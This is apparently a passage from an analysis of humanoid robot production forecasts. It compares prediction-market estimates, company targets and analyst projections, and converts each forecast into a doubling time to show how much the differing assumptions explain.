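| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
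|---|---:|---:|
| Robots on the market can assemble IKEA furniture alone | November 2029 | 32 |
| Robots on the market can build a personal computer alone | February 2030 | 23 |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house alone | August 2032 | 16 |
| A state or organisation starts a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031 | 60% | 21 |
| Chinese makers' share of precision reducer shipments by the end of 2030 | 67% | 11 |

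These are small groups, and their estimates can change quickly. In June, the estimate for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030, six months later than it had been in October. On Metaculus (2024), the estimated chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn from video would cost less than $20,000 before 2030 rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% by July 2026.

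The only forecasting questions about robot numbers are older ones. In October 2025, the Metaculus estimate for humanoid sales by 2030 was 3.47 million. That December, traders on RemNi's play-money market, *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?*, gave a 76% chance that makers would build a million humanoids in total before 2033. Makers will have built about 70,000 by the end of 2026, so annual output would need to grow roughly 31% a year to reach a million in time. Output more than tripled this year, so 76% looks low unless demand from research and entertainment collapses before factories want the robots.

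Expert panels are little help in predicting how many robots factories will make. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a panel of experts and people with strong forecasting records, but its main questions were about AI's abilities and its effects on society.

### Company targets and results

Companies have mostly been more optimistic than forecasters, and several have missed their targets. A forecaster on Metaculus noted in September 2024 that Musk planned to use Tesla's humanoids inside the company by 2025 and mass-produce them for other companies from 2026. In July 2026 Tesla was still installing its first production lines at Fremont. Earlier individual forecasts of whether Tesla would mass-produce the robots ranged from 1% to 99.9%, and the forecaster who gave 99.9% cited Musk's latest earnings call at the time.

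Agility set a target of 10,000 robots a year for its RoboFab factory and shipped about 150 in 2025. Figure used two humanoids in its pilot at BMW and, according to a trader's comment on Manifold's *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?*, plans to deploy 100,000 by 2028.

Brooks cites the boldest target, from a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots, more than five times the total worldwide shipments that Bank of America forecasts through 2030. The Norwegian company 1X already rents out a household humanoid for $499 a month, Fortune reports. Three years of rent would bring in about $18,000, roughly half the cost of the parts in a Chinese humanoid. Unless the robot is unusually cheap to make or lasts much longer than three years, 1X is probably losing money to attract early customers.

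Missed targets have not stopped investment. State of AI considers its own sceptical forecast right about the product but wrong about investment. Investors put roughly $3 billion into humanoids in 2025, twice as much as in 2024, and valued Figure at $39 billion. This money could pay for production lines before the robots are useful, which would shorten the delay once they are. The investment does not show whether customers will reorder or how much maintenance the robots will need.

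Professional forecasters can also be too optimistic. Bank of America expected 90,000 humanoid shipments in 2026, about two-thirds more than makers are now on course to ship. Its forecast of 1.2 million in 2030 is still possible. Shipments would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year to reach it, which is slower than their growth in 2026.

### How much the assumptions explain

The forecasts make different assumptions, some of them implicit, about what robots can do, who runs the factories and when growth begins. The last column converts each forecast into a doubling time. Lee's doubling time is for the number of robots in use, starting from today's 70,000, and Forethought's is for the whole stock of machines.

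| Forecast | Ability assumed | Who runs the factories | Clock starts | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Bank of America: 1.2 million a year in 2030 | Gradual progress | People | 2026 | 13 months |
| Denain and Rivière: 1.5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030 | Most manual tasks | People | End of 2027 | 6 to 12 months |
| Lee: 100 million to a billion in use after 10 to 20 years | Human-level body and control | People | First such prototype | 9 to 23 months |
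| Forethought: doubling in about a year | Nearly all work | AI and robots | Once robots do the physical work | 12 months |
| Todd: a billion a year in under 5 years | Many physical jobs | People, perhaps with AI | Once robots can replace workers | under 4 months |
| Reader's reply: a billion a year after 1 year | Superintelligence | Superintelligence | When it arrives | 3 weeks |
| Brooks: hands far below human level beyond 2036 | Gradual progress | People | 2026 | – |
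| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders: 60% for robots at scale by 2043 | AI that does human work cheaply | People and AI | 2023 | – |

Measured this way, the first four forecasts are close together, even though Lee's sounds like a prediction of slow growth. Lee mainly disagrees about the start date, because he doesn't think anyone has built the prototype.

The date when capable robots arrive can matter more than the growth rate. Suppose output grows 38% a year until they arrive, then doubles every ten months. If they arrive at the end of 2035 instead of the end of 2027, output at the end of 2035 will be about one-sixtieth as large. By comparison, the top of Denain and Rivière's range in the table is about seven times the bottom.

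The Metaculus estimates suggest that the end of 2027 is too early for the jump in demand. Assembling furniture is much easier than most manual work, and forecasters don't expect robots on the market to do it on their own until late 2029. If demand jumped then, Denain and Rivière's range for 2030 would apply to the end of 2032. If demand jumped only when robots could build a small house, the range would apply to 2035.

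Todd and the reader who replied to him expect much faster growth than the others, largely because both treat the world's car factories as capacity that can switch to robots within a few years, or within months under a superintelligence. Todd accepts that growth could slow considerably after that, because companies would have to build new plants. Start dates don't explain the gap, and neither does handing the factories over to AI, since Forethought assumes the same and still starts from a doubling time of about a year. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of a car factory, and of its suppliers' machinery, can be used to make robot joints. Tesla's refit at Fremont is an early test of this, although it covers one plant and a company that designs its own robot.
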